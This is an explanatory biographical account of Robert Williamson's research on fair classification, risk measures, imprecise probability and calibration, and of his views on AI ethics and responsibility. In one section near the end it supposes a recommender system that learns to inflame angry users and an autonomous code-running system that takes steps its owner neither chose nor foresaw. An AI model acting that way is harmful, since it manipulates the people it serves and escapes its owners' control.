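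Other researchers had derived rules of this kind for perfect fairness. Menon and Williamson extended them to approximate fairness, which a bank would need to choose a point between the extremes. The formula also gives a practical method, which is to fit one model for p and another for g and then combine them. Changing λ moves the thresholds and requires no retraining. On a German credit data set with age as the sensitive feature, the method was generally competitive with an existing one by Zafar and colleagues, and made fewer errors when the fairness requirement was strict.

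Fairness reduces accuracy through the applicants whose decisions change, and each change adds to the expected error in proportion to how far p(x) is from the usual threshold of 0.5. Refusing someone with a repayment probability of 0.55 is a mistake 55% of the time, while approving them is a mistake 45% of the time, so switching from approval to refusal adds 10 percentage points to the chance of error. Refusing someone with a probability of 0.9 adds 80 points. A bank with many borderline applicants can therefore even out its approval rates with little loss of accuracy.

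The total depends on how closely p and g are aligned, that is, whether the applicants who look likely to repay are also the ones who look likely to be over 25. In an artificial example from the preprint, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, people repay exactly when x is above 0, and they belong to the sensitive group exactly when x is above t. At t = 0 the group is exactly the people who repay, so a perfectly accurate lender approves everyone in the group and nobody outside it, and can reduce the gap in approval rates only by making mistakes. At t = 0.5 the same lender approves everyone in the group and a third of the others, so the gap is 67 percentage points with no loss of accuracy.

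A better algorithm can't remove this trade-off, because it is inherent in the problem. But the theory assumes that the true probabilities are known. Menon and Williamson left the effects of a finite sample to later work, and *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) is one of the papers that addresses them. The theory also measures accuracy against the recorded outcomes. If those records are skewed against one group, part of the measured loss of accuracy may not be a real loss.

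### Giving more weight to the worst-off groups

The 2018 theory handles only two groups, but real populations divide in many ways at once, and some features, such as income, have no natural groups. In *Fairness Risk Measures* (2019), Williamson and Menon proposed a method for all these cases. By then Menon had moved to Google.

Their method first computes the risk separately for each group. Ordinary learning minimises the average of these group risks, which can hide a very bad result for a small group. Williamson and Menon replace the average with a risk measure, a rule that summarises a spread of losses in one number, and they list seven conditions that it should satisfy. Four of them carry most of the meaning:

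- If every group's risk falls, the overall figure must not rise.
- Unequal risks must give a figure above their average.
- Only the sizes and risks of the groups count, and not which group has which risk.
- Nobody should be able to lower the figure just by dividing people into finer groups.

Financial mathematicians had already studied measures with these properties to judge how much a portfolio might lose. Williamson and Menon acknowledge that the mathematics was not new and say their contribution was to apply it to fairness.

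Their main example is conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a number α between 0 and 1, CVaR at level α is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. If a classifier has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on four groups of equal size, its average loss is 0.2. Its CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average over the worst half, (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. A second classifier with a loss of 0.25 on every group has a higher average loss, 0.25, but a lower CVaR, also 0.25. Ordinary learning minimises the average loss and would therefore select the first classifier, while minimising CVaR at this level would select the second.

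As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the average, which Williamson and Menon connect with the economist John Harsanyi's idea of an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone. As α approaches 1, it becomes the loss of the worst-off group, 0.4 in the example, in line with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst position as good as possible. A designer can choose any value of α in between.

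For computation there is an equivalent formula,

CVaR = minimum over ρ of { ρ + average of max(0, L − ρ) / (1 − α) },

where L stands for the group losses. In the example the minimum is at ρ = 0.2, where the formula gives 0.2 + 0.05/0.5 = 0.3. If the original loss is convex, the new objective is convex too, so asking for fairness does not make the problem much harder to solve. The formula also connects the paper to Williamson's earlier work. The ν-SVM of 2000 turns out to minimise a CVaR in which every training example is a group of its own, and ν is the fraction of examples that count as the worst.

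Williamson and Menon ran small experiments on an artificial data set and the Adult census data, with gender as the sensitive feature. They tried nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results for each over 100 random splits, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Their curves show that as α rose, the gap between the two groups' risks narrowed and the average risk went up. On a single split, they also compared CVaR with a standard SVM and a fairness method by Donini and colleagues, and found that CVaR gave relatively favourable trade-offs for suitable α. In the preprint, they had instead measured fairness by equality of opportunity, and called the results generally competitive with Donini's.

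These tests show little more than that the method runs and that α has the intended effect. The published comparison measures risk by the training loss, not the number of wrong decisions. With only two equally weighted groups, CVaR at any α of 0.5 or above is the risk of the worse-off group, so the main experiments barely test the method on many groups, the case it was designed for. Later researchers have taken up that case. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) cites the paper along with work by Paes and colleagues that uses CVaR to test fairness across many groups.

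### Can a formula settle what is fair?

The main objection to all this work is that no statistical criterion can determine what is fair. A model can equalise risk between groups, for instance, by treating the better-off group worse. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) discusses this problem in healthcare, where a hospital could make a diagnostic model perfectly fair in this sense by degrading it for the patients it serves best. The paper leaves that decision to policymakers, as a matter outside algorithm design.

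CVaR avoids this problem. If two groups have losses of 0.1 and 0.4, raising the first to 0.4 makes them equal, but it can't lower the CVaR at any level. The wider objection remains, because someone still has to choose the groups, the loss function and α.

Williamson and Menon concede much of this. They write that "we do not claim that these are the only legitimate measures", and they expect the loss function to capture everything that matters about the problem apart from fairness. They also cite an experiment by Traub and colleagues on people's attitudes to trading total welfare against equality, in which something between Harsanyi's and Rawls's principles fitted the answers best. This gives some support to an intermediate α, although what people prefer may not be what is just. They reply, in effect, that a formula can usefully make a moral choice explicit and show its consequences, but that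 someone else must still make the choice. Williamson returned to the relation between ethics and technology in *The AI of Ethics*.

### Humanising Machine Intelligence

Meanwhile ANU was setting up a project in which philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists would work on such choices together. On 19 September 2018, four teams presented ideas to the university's Grand Challenges scheme, which would fund one of them. The first was Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI). Higher Education Whisperer's blog post from that evening, *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), has "Professor Robert C Williamson" beside its account of the pitch, apparently as a photo caption.

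HMI won, and started in 2019 under the philosopher Seth Lazar. According to ANU's launch announcement, the university would give it more than A$1.5 million a year for at least three years. Vice-chancellor Brian Schmidt launched it on 9 August. In the announcement, ANU wrote of designing "Australian values" into AI, but Lazar explained that he did not assume what those values were, or that Australians agreed on them. He argued that AI systems cannot be morally neutral, and that a democracy should decide which values to build in through deliberation, public discussion and press scrutiny as well as voting.

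By August 2020 the project had ten chief investigators from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law, along with nine research fellows and three doctoral students (ANU, 2020). They worked on four themes: the use of AI by governments and platforms to exercise power, personalised content and prices, moral decision-making by autonomous systems, and the ways people and machines affect each other. For each theme, they planned to study existing systems, then work on the underlying moral and technical questions, and then design better ones. Several themes raised questions of fairness, such as whether insurers should use personal data to set individual prices.

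Williamson's formal position in HMI is unclear. The 2020 document does not name the ten investigators, and Williamson's CV does not mention the project, though it says he had "refocussed" on the theoretical foundations of ethical machine learning. There is some evidence of an exchange of ideas. The 2019 paper thanks Katie Steele for useful discussions, and the ANU School of Philosophy lists Steele, one of its philosophers, among the colleagues who joined Lazar at the launch. HMI continued after Williamson left for Tübingen, and by 2023 the computer scientist Lexing Xie was directing it, according to UT Austin (2023).

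In *Assessing AI Fairness in Finance* (2022), Williamson and several co-authors examined what a bank should do in practice if society demands that its AI systems be fair. His papers with Menon supply some of the tools. A bank can measure the risk for each group of customers and calculate how much accuracy it would lose by narrowing the gaps between groups. It first has to decide which groups to compare and how bad each kind of wrong decision is, and be ready to defend those choices to its customers and regulators.

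## The Tübingen chair and his public views on AI, 2021 to 2026

Williamson started in Tübingen on 1 April 2021, after three decades at ANU. His chair was new and funded by a Cluster of Excellence, a large research programme of the kind that German universities win in a national competition. *Robert Williamson moves to Tübingen*, an announcement from the regional AI research network Cyber Valley, gives the chair's grade as W3, the highest for a professor in Germany. The cluster, "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", began in 2019, and its partners include two Max Planck institutes. The University of Tübingen (2025) announced that the cluster had won a second round of funding, which runs from January 2026.

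Williamson already knew Tübingen from his 2006 visit and from working with Bernhard Schölkopf, who had settled there. In India Education Diary's *University of Tübingen*, a repost of the university's introduction of its new professors, he calls Tübingen the best place in Europe, and by now in the world, for the research he wants to do. He says that most people in machine learning develop algorithms for specific technical problems, whereas he wants to think about how machine learning systems behave at a higher level, including what happens once they become part of society.

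The Foundations of Machine Learning Systems (FMLS) group says the word "systems" is essential because machine learning has an effect only within larger systems, which include people. Christian Fröhlich and Rabanus Derr co-wrote much of the group's work on probability. Other co-authors from these years include Benedikt Höltgen, Laura Iacovissi and Armando Cabrera Pacheco. Wenkai Xu was a postdoc in the group in 2023 and 2024 and then became an assistant professor at Warwick, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. Several abstracts in the group's list of *Publications* come with a haiku, including one for a paper on the geometry of loss functions.

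In spring 2026 Williamson still held the chair and was a principal investigator at the Tübingen AI Center and a member of the cluster.

### Frequencies that never settle

Williamson's 1990s papers on learning theory assumed, like almost everyone's, that a fixed probability distribution generates the data. His group now studies what to do when that assumption fails. It can fail because people change their behaviour in response to predictions, and organisations change how they collect data. The share of fraudulent payments, for example, may then keep changing no matter how many payments are counted.

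*Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) addresses the most basic version of the problem. A strict frequentist defines an event's probability as the limit of the share of trials in which it occurs, as the number of trials grows indefinitely. Richard von Mises built a theory on this idea in 1919 but had to assume that the limit exists.

The share of 1s in a sequence need not settle at any value. One example is a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The share of 1s is 5/7 after the four 1s, 5/15 after the eight 0s, 21/31 after the next sixteen 1s and 21/63 after the thirty-two 0s that follow. Each block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so it always pulls the share back. The share is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block of 0s and gets ever closer to 2/3 at the ends of the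 blocks of 1s. If all the blocks had the same length, it would settle at one half.

Fröhlich and his co-authors keep both ends of the swing. If sₙ(A) is the share of the first n trials in which event A occurs, then

upper probability of A = lim sup sₙ(A), lower probability of A = lim inf sₙ(A).

The upper probability is the highest value that the share keeps returning close to, however long the sequence runs, and the lower probability is the lowest such value. For the event "1" in the doubling sequence, they are 2/3 and 1/3. When the two are equal, the event has an ordinary probability. The gap between them would remain even for someone who had seen the whole endless sequence, unlike the bounds in Williamson's doctoral thesis, which came from ignorance about how quantities depend on each other and could narrow with more knowledge.

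The usual defence of stable frequencies is the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of independent draws from one distribution converges with probability 1. Fröhlich and colleagues reply that the theorem assumes a probability measure, so it can't establish that frequencies in the world converge. No finite amount of data could refute the assumption. They cite measurements Gorban collected in which frequencies kept fluctuating over very long observation periods.

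Their upper and lower probabilities obey the same rules as those of Peter Walley, who had developed imprecise probability as a theory of personal belief. In Walley's theory, the two numbers describe the prices at which someone is willing to bet. Conversely, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, every set of beliefs that satisfies Walley's rules matches some sequence, so a person with imprecise beliefs can be understood as reasoning about frequencies that never settle. With three outcomes, for example, the shares of the three outcomes fix a point in a triangle, and a set of probabilities is a region of that triangle. Fröhlich and his co-authors construct a sequence whose point travels round the edge of the region for ever.

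*Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (2023), the shorter conference version, credits Fröhlich with most of the content. It credits Williamson with supervising, suggesting the comparison with Walley, and doing most of the proof that every such set of beliefs has a matching sequence.

The theory has a serious practical limitation, which they acknowledge: no finite part of a sequence constrains its limit. Anything could follow the first thousand terms of the doubling sequence. Learning from real data requires further assumptions about how the sequence behaves, which they left to later work. In *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) studied some candidates. They report a negative result on estimating how unstable the overall frequencies are, but argue that it does not warrant pessimism. So far the work explains what an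 imprecise probability could mean better than it shows how to estimate one from data.

### Upper probabilities and risk measures

The same construction works for losses. Suppose an insurer pays €3 for every 1 in the doubling sequence and nothing for a 0. The average cost per trial swings between about €1 and €2. If the insurer charges €1.50 per trial, its average shortfall will keep returning to about 50 cents per trial, however long it stays in business. The lowest charge at which the average shortfall approaches zero is €2, the upper limit of the average cost. This upper limit is a coherent risk measure, the kind of rule that Williamson and Menon had used in 2019 to combine the losses of different groups.

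A risk measure gives an event's upper probability when it is applied to a bet that loses 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. In the earlier example of four equal groups with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, each group is a quarter of the population, but its upper probability under conditional value at risk (CVaR) at α = 0.5 is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The CVaR of the losses is the highest weighted average possible when no group gets more than half the weight. Putting half the weight on the group with loss 0.4 and half on the one with loss 0.2 gives 0.3, the same as the average over the worst half of the population. A designer who minimises this CVaR is therefore also preparing for a future population in which the mix of groups has changed.

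*Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) studies a large family of such measures, the spectral risk measures, which are weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. Different risk measures can give the same upper probability, and the paper sorts all coherent risk measures into layers by the upper probability they give. Deciding how much more weight a rare event should get than its frequency suggests therefore narrows the choice of risk measure but does not fully determine it.

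### Comparing forecasts and problems

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Researchers on fairness and trustworthy AI have produced many variants of this condition. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) sorts these variants by purpose.

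One purpose of calibration is that outcomes should match what was forecast. If a forecaster gives the median temperature as 20 degrees, half of the days with that forecast should be no warmer than 20. Derr and his co-authors call this "property calibration", since the median is a property of the distribution of outcomes. Another purpose is that people who act on forecasts should be able to work out their losses in advance, which is called "decision calibration". A fruit grower who leaves the trees bare whenever the forecast probability of frost is 10%, and loses 0.8 on a frosty night, expects to lose an average of 0.08 per night. If frost comes on 20% of those nights, the average loss is 0.16. For events that either happen or don't, the two purposes lead to the same condition, given suitable choices. When there are more possible outcomes, the conditions can differ, and a third type, "distribution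 calibration", covers both. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

Williamson also continued the project he had begun with Mark Reid to describe how learning problems relate to one another. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (Mémoli, Vose and Williamson, 2025) defines a distance between whole problems, called the Risk distance. It draws on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. If noise or a biased sample moves a problem only a short distance, its effects are limited, and the Risk distance quantifies that limit.

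Williamson co-wrote two other papers on corrupted data. Long and Servedio had found a failure with flipped labels, which Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) traced to the restriction to linear rules. Hundreds of earlier papers had blamed convex losses or the algorithms. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2024) classified the ways data can be corrupted. They showed that label errors change only the loss function, so a corrected loss can compensate for them. Errors in the recorded features also affect the class of available rules, and for these errors the researchers proved a negative result about correcting the loss. This matters for records about people, where an income or address is as likely to be wrong as an outcome.

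### Fairness as a kind of randomness

Besides a limiting frequency, von Mises required of his sequences that no rule for picking out some of the trials in advance should change that frequency, because a gambler could make money from such a rule. In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2024) noticed that common definitions of fairness have the same form as this requirement.

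Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants. A selection rule goes through its decisions in order and picks only those about people over 25. If half of these are also approvals, the decisions are random with respect to the rule. Younger applicants must then have the same approval rate, so the bank also meets demographic parity for age.

Von Mises had to specify his selection rules because, except in trivial cases, no sequence passes the test for every possible rule. A rule that happened to select exactly the approved applicants, for example, would give an approval rate of 100%. Similarly, a bank cannot treat every conceivable group alike, because the people it turned down are also a group. Derr and Williamson conclude that both randomness and fairness are relative to a choice that someone has to make and defend. Calling a data set random is the same kind of assumption as deciding that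 age matters for fairness but shoe size does not.

In the paper they call the equivalence a hypothesis, but in a talk the same year Williamson went further and said the two are "essentially the same thing". The formal point holds for definitions of fairness that require a decision to be independent of group membership, but it doesn't cover the CVaR method of 2019, which allows some inequality. The reasons for choosing also differ, since a statistician picks selection rules so that inference will work, while a legislature protects certain groups because of how others have treated them.

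### Who is responsible for a machine's decision

In the book chapter *The AI of ethics* (2021), Williamson argued that people had the ethics of AI largely backwards. He sees AI as an extension of human reasoning, like writing or mathematics. He thinks the harm stems from how people use it, and that better reasoning tools can help solve ethical problems.

He gave a short version in a blog post, *AI as Mediator* (2021). Suppose he resolves to take an umbrella whenever his phone forecasts a chance of rain above 30%. Williamson says that he made the decision when he adopted the rule, and delegated only its execution, whereas many critics of AI would say that the phone now decides for him. If he leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked, he is responsible. An explicit rule also has an advantage over a daily hunch, because he can check how well it works and improve it.

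He extends this to all decisions that involve AI, arguing that each can be traced back to one or more people who commissioned it. He thinks talk of biased algorithms helps those people hide, and he suspects the motives of advertising companies that sponsor research on bias and fairness. He writes that Google or Facebook may guard personal data perfectly and still use it to influence people who don't notice. He calls this business model "manipulation as a service" and considers it a bigger ethical problem than the technology.

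The argument works well for a bank that turns down a loan and blames its software. The bank chose the software and what it should optimise, so it owes the applicant an answer. But explicit rules alone are not enough to bring the hoped-for improvement in conduct. An advertising system is also an explicit mathematical rule, which its owners measure and improve every day. The people it affects can't inspect it, and it is designed to serve the company's goal rather than theirs.

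He also stretches the word "manipulation" when he writes that advertising works only if it manipulates. An advertisement that tells someone about a cheaper train ticket can work by informing them. His later research gives some reason for caution about how well companies can read individuals. Remeli, Hardt and Williamson (2024) collected 6.25 million posts from more than five thousand users of X and their contacts, and tested how well three language models could predict what a user would write next. Predictability was low, about the same as for financial news without context. A user's own earlier posts improved the predictions more than their contacts' posts did. However, a company can influence what people buy without being able to predict what they will write.

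Williamson also writes in the post that we need to worry about losing our own autonomy to corporations, not about "the gain of autonomy of some self-directed technology". He gives no separate argument that self-directed technology is harmless.

Many researchers would reject that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers questions about AI systems both as tools and as subjects in their own right, while Williamson's post deals only with AI as a tool. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines manipulation that a system's designers may not have intended. It finds that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which are hard to establish for a machine. For example, a video service might train its recommendation system to maximise viewing time. If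 angry people watch longer, the system may start showing them whatever makes them angry, though nobody at the company planned it or knows about it.

Williamson could answer that the company chose viewing time as the target and is responsible for the result. That is right, but it doesn't explain how the harm happens. When a bridge collapses, a court can hold the builder liable, but engineers must still find out why the steel failed. The umbrella example also makes delegation look safer than it is, because a weather forecast can only be right or wrong, while a system that writes and runs its own code can take steps that its owner neither chose nor foresaw. Holding the owner responsible gives the owner a reason to prevent such steps but doesn't show how to prevent them.

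In the post, Williamson says that the people who commission a technology should be held to account, and that society needs better ways of tracing decisions back to them. He proposes no particular law. His view fits the 2015 report on technology in Australia, whose team recommended that laws deal with the effects of using a technology.

### Machine learning as persuasion

In April 2026 he published an essay, *The rhetoric of machine learning*, in which he returns to manipulation as a service. He mainly argues that machine learning is a form of rhetoric, the art of persuasion, and not a neutral way of building models of the world from data. In November 2024 he had given a talk with the same title, which he hoped to turn into a longer essay.

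In the talk, Williamson (2024) argues that machine learning is persuasive partly because its practitioners deny that they are persuading anyone. They call their work "data-driven" and speak of the intrinsic structure of the data, as if the data needed no interpretation. He replies that data have no structure apart from the process that produced them, in which people chose the categories and decided whom to count. He would like every data set to come with a record of that process, as electronic components come with data sheets.

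His best example is a Facebook survey about Covid vaccination. It had 250,000 responses, but Bradley and colleagues calculated that it was about as informative as a random sample of 10, which typically misses a true figure of 50% by about 16 percentage points. More responses reduce chance errors, but they don't correct the error that arises when people who answer surveys differ from people who don't. Programmers who train a model on whatever data they can find run the same risk, and the customary statement that the data are independent draws from some distribution hides it.

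This criticism applies to Williamson's own earlier theorems, most of which begin with such a distribution. In *Which Distribution Were You Sampled From?*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) propose that in some settings the analyst instead start from a finite population, such as all of a hospital's patients this year, and describe how the sample came from it. They find that classical learning theory needs almost no change. The advantage is that the analyst has to specify the population and how its members got into the sample.

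His second complaint is that statistics describes groups, while a prediction usually affects one person. He says you learn "nothing" about him from knowing that half the people at a conference are vegetarian. That is too strong, because a caterer guessing what he eats would be right to order differently if the figure were 5%. But each person belongs to many groups with different rates, and no calculation determines which groups should count when deciding on a loan or a university place.

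He also wants the field to move on from benchmarks, which reduce a method's worth to one score on one data set. This is in some tension with his umbrella rule, which he recommended because its performance could be measured. The two views are compatible if a score is only part of the case for a method, and he objects mainly to treating it as the only justification.

The talk is least convincing on large language models. Williamson calls them a "cliché generator" because, he says, they are probability distributions that produce the most likely text. But sampling from a distribution does not always give the most likely output, and even the most likely answer to a hard question may be new and correct if the model has learned enough about the subject. Developers also train models with rewards for right answers, which moves the output away from what is merely common in the training text. His complaint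 that many developers don't say what data they used is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

He ends with a list of proposals, one of which bears on the danger he had set aside in 2021. He says people should think of technology as delegation, never as an agent. His example, from the sociologist Bruno Latour, is the speed bump, to which a town delegates the job of slowing drivers. He accepts that complex devices will be black boxes, provided each has a manual that describes how it will behave. Nobody can yet write such a manual for a large language model that acts on its own, so by Williamson's standard, both the technology's behaviour and the people who commission it deserve attention.
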